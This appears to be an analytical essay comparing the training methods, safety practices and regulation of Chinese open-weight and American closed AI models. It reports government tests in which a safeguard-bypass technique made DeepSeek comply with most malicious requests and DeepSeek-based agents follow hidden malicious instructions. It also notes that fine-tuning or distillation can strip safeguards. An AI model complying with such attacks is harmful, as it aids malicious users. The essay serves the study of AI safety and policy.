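DeepSeek's widely quoted cost of $5.6 million comes from multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by a rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek said in its technical report that this figure leaves out earlier research and experiments. The American agencies say it also leaves out the cost of distilled data.

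Moonshot adapted a training algorithm called Muon to large models in 2025, and reported reaching the same loss with about half the compute of the standard method. A later version let it train Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in the loss, a common problem that can ruin weeks of work. Researchers at Alibaba studied why language models direct so much attention to the first token of a text, whatever it is. They found that adding a small gate to each attention layer mostly removed the effect and made training more stable. Their paper won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2025. The Alibaba work shows knowledge of how models work internally as well as engineering skill, though on a narrow question.

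Recorded Future (2025), a security company, likewise attributes DeepSeek's gains to innovation, openness, skilled people and a talent for adopting rivals' techniques. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which scored 148.2 in January 2026, was trained with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Grok 4, released the previous July by Elon Musk's xAI, a much richer newcomer, scored 147.4 with roughly 86 times as much training compute. The compute estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and Moonshot had half a year longer to learn from other developers and possibly to distil their models. Even so, the company with less compute seems to have had better methods.

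The claim that these developers understand less is therefore mostly wrong about how to train models, but it may be right about how models fail. Chinese companies publish a great deal about how they train their models and comparatively little about how those models fail, while Anthropic and OpenAI do roughly the opposite. Companies may know more than they publish, but outsiders can judge them only by what they test and disclose.

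### The people who download and adapt

Probably a few dozen developers train leading open models from scratch, but far more people download and modify those models. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosted over two million by late 2025, most of them variations on a small number of originals.

Cost is a large part of the appeal of open-weight models. The head of the software company Kong told Axios that their use had surged because flagship models were "too expensive". Mozilla's chief technology officer said cheaper models can do many routine tasks for as little as a fiftieth of the cost. AISI found that hacking tasks that both models always solved cost $12.50 each with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. People can also run smaller models on their own computers. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics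 card match the frontier within a year.

People who adapt open-weight models plainly have less engineering know-how than the models' developers. But they may know their own field much better, like the meteorologists who fine-tuned GraphCast. A hospital might be very good at judging a model's mistakes about patients, even if it is a poor judge of the model's general behaviour.

Open weights make responsibility for safety harder to assign. Anyone with a copy of the weights can remove a model's safeguards, or weaken them by accident while fine-tuning it for something else. The original developer tested a different version, but whoever modified the model may assume that those tests still apply. Nobody can count how many of the people who modify models run their own tests.

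Distillation can also fail to pass on a model's safeguards. A student model trained only on its teacher's answers to maths and coding questions gets few examples of refusals, so it has little chance to learn when to refuse. The Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, raises this concern about Chinese models for military and public-security use. The White House also warned in April 2026 that distillation can strip guardrails from models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But a careful developer can add its own safety training afterwards.

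### Safety practice compared

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has outside experts grade companies' safety work in its AI Safety Index. The experts consider testing, published frameworks, handling of current harms, plans for more dangerous systems and several other subjects. The grades in the December 2025 edition were low and fell into two groups.

| Developer | Grade | Score out of 4.3 | Weights of its strongest model at the time |
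|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.67 | Closed |
| OpenAI | C+ | 2.31 | Closed |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.08 | Closed |
| xAI | D | 1.17 | Closed |
| Z.ai | D | 1.12 | Open |
| Meta | D | 1.10 | Open |
| DeepSeek | D | 1.02 | Open |
| Alibaba | D− | 0.98 | Closed |

The three companies at the top were also the only ones of the seven in the previous edition to report substantial tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological or cyber attacks. Their frameworks set out which abilities would require stronger protection. These measures didn't prevent the Mythos 5 incident, so a relatively good grade doesn't mean a company's models are safe.

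The index measures disclosure as much as practice, which may be unfair to companies that report to regulators privately or publish in another language. Tests of the models themselves avoid this problem. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used a common technique for bypassing safeguards in 2025, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. DeepSeek-based agents were also 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own servers, so the results don't reflect any filters on DeepSeek's website, but people who download the model don't get those filters either.

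The newer models do not seem to be much better protected. AISI says safeguards hardly interfered with its hacking tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, though significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. CAISI is part of the US government and may not be a neutral judge of Chinese products, but tests by AISI, its British counterpart, support its conclusion on this point.

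Chinese developers have made some safety commitments. Z.ai signed the international commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, which included a promise to publish a framework for severe risks. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic commitments on testing and transparency. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, published the most detailed Chinese framework in July 2025 with Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy. It sets "yellow lines" that call for extra precautions and "red lines" that a model must not cross. The laboratory has tested other developers' models against these lines, but they don't bind the companies that build China's best-known models.

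### What the differences follow

The grades and tests don't show that safety practice follows engineering know-how. If it did, Moonshot and DeepSeek would do well, and their training methods would come with careful testing. Safety practice is more closely connected with knowledge of how models fail, but that knowledge may be more a result of good practice than its cause, since companies learn about failures by testing their models thoroughly.

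Having money isn't enough to make a developer do safety work either. Meta, Alibaba and xAI could all easily afford the tests that Anthropic runs, yet they got about the same grade as Z.ai, which is far smaller. A small company can't afford some safety work, such as searching hundreds of millions of transcripts, but writing a framework or running a standard set of tests costs very little compared with a training run. For example, AISI's attacks on the simulated network cost between about $1 and $85 each.

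Openness explains less of the difference between the two groups than one might expect. The open-weight developers in the table are all in the lower group, but so are xAI and Alibaba, whose strongest models were closed. OpenAI has released both open and closed models. Before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it trained a private version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a malicious user could make of it. It concluded that even this version fell short of its threshold for high risk, and had outside experts review the method. Releasing weights rules out some safeguards, such as monitoring users, blocking accounts and withdrawing a model. Developers can still test a model before releasing it, and the loss of those safeguards, if anything, makes testing more important.

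Law seems to affect what companies test. Chinese developers must register public chatbots with the government, and a 2024 technical standard calls for checking their models with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. Many of these risks involve banned political content, discrimination and privacy, and hardly any involve a model helping with a biological weapon or evading control. Chinese companies therefore do a good deal of testing, but mostly for other dangers. In the United States, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published theirs voluntarily, so the law wasn't their reason for starting.

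Eight companies are too few to separate these causes, especially since most of the open-weight developers are Chinese, work under the same laws and have less compute than their American rivals. Still, weak understanding is unlikely to be the main cause of poor safety practice, because engineering know-how isn't what separates xAI, Meta and DeepSeek from Google DeepMind. Legal requirements and differences in what company leaders consider dangerous are a more likely explanation.

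### Rules that depend on compute or revenue

Lawmakers usually want to regulate the most powerful models without burdening every start-up, so they set numerical thresholds. California's law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and puts most of its duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses a $500 million revenue threshold to determine which developers must publish frameworks and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

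The open-weight models are well below the American compute threshold. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is less than a tenth of California's threshold and just under Europe's. Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴. As training becomes more efficient, more capable models will fall below both thresholds.

Distillation makes compute an even worse guide to capability. Suppose one company uses 10²⁶ operations to train a teacher model, and another uses 5 × 10²⁴ to train a student model on the teacher's answers. Part of the student's ability comes from the teacher's training, but a rule that counts only the student's operations leaves out the teacher's, which are 20 times as many.

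A revenue threshold of $500 million misses different developers. Alibaba's revenue is far above that, but Z.ai's was only about $43 million in 2024, according to its stock-market prospectus, and could stay below the threshold for years even with rapid growth. A company that gives its weights away also earns nothing when others run the copies, so thousands of businesses could be using its model while its revenue stayed small. Whatever the company's revenue, a state law may be difficult to enforce against a foreign developer that publishes weights on a website.

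Voluntary schemes can also leave out open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's new framework for reviewing models' hacking ability covers certain closed frontier models but apparently no open ones so far.

A good defence of thresholds is that dangerous abilities usually appear first in the largest developers' models, so rules for those developers can reveal a danger four to seven months before open models catch up. Governments can use that time only if they learn what the tests found and act on it quickly, and a legislature that takes two years to pass a law will be far too late.

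Rules could instead depend on what a model can do. AISI's hacking tests measure GLM-5.2 and Claude the same way, whatever they cost to train. But somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the rule applies, and the test may miss an ability that users discover later. Rules could require a quick test for every model above a low compute threshold, and further tests depending on the result. Adapters would still be difficult to cover, because there are so many of them and they may use very little compute.

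### Outside scrutiny

Open weights also let people outside a company check its claims. CAISI and AISI could examine the Chinese models on their own computers without asking the developers. Much of the recent interpretability research described earlier depended on open models, and an AISI team relies on open weights for some of its safety research. A downloaded model stays the same, so researchers can repeat an experiment years later, whereas a company can change or retire a closed model at any time.

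When a developer publishes a model's weights, more people can examine the model and should find more of its faults. Some of those people will know about subjects that the developer doesn't. But weights don't include the training data or the history of the training run. If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos 5, researchers could have searched the network for the source of its poor reasoning, but they would still have had to guess which part of the training caused it.

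Defenders can use open models as well as study them. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly. The two are partly talking about different defenders, since Hugging Face's security engineers can start using a new model the same day, while most hospitals have to wait for a supplier.

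Scrutiny also helps less when nobody can act on what it finds. If outsiders find a serious danger in a closed model, its developer can add a filter or withdraw the model the same day. The developer of an open model can publish a safer version and ask people to switch, but the people most likely to misuse the old version have no reason to. Barnett rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. For models well short of that level, the benefits of openness may easily outweigh the risk. But the developer has to judge which kind of model it has before release, when outsiders haven't yet seen the weights.
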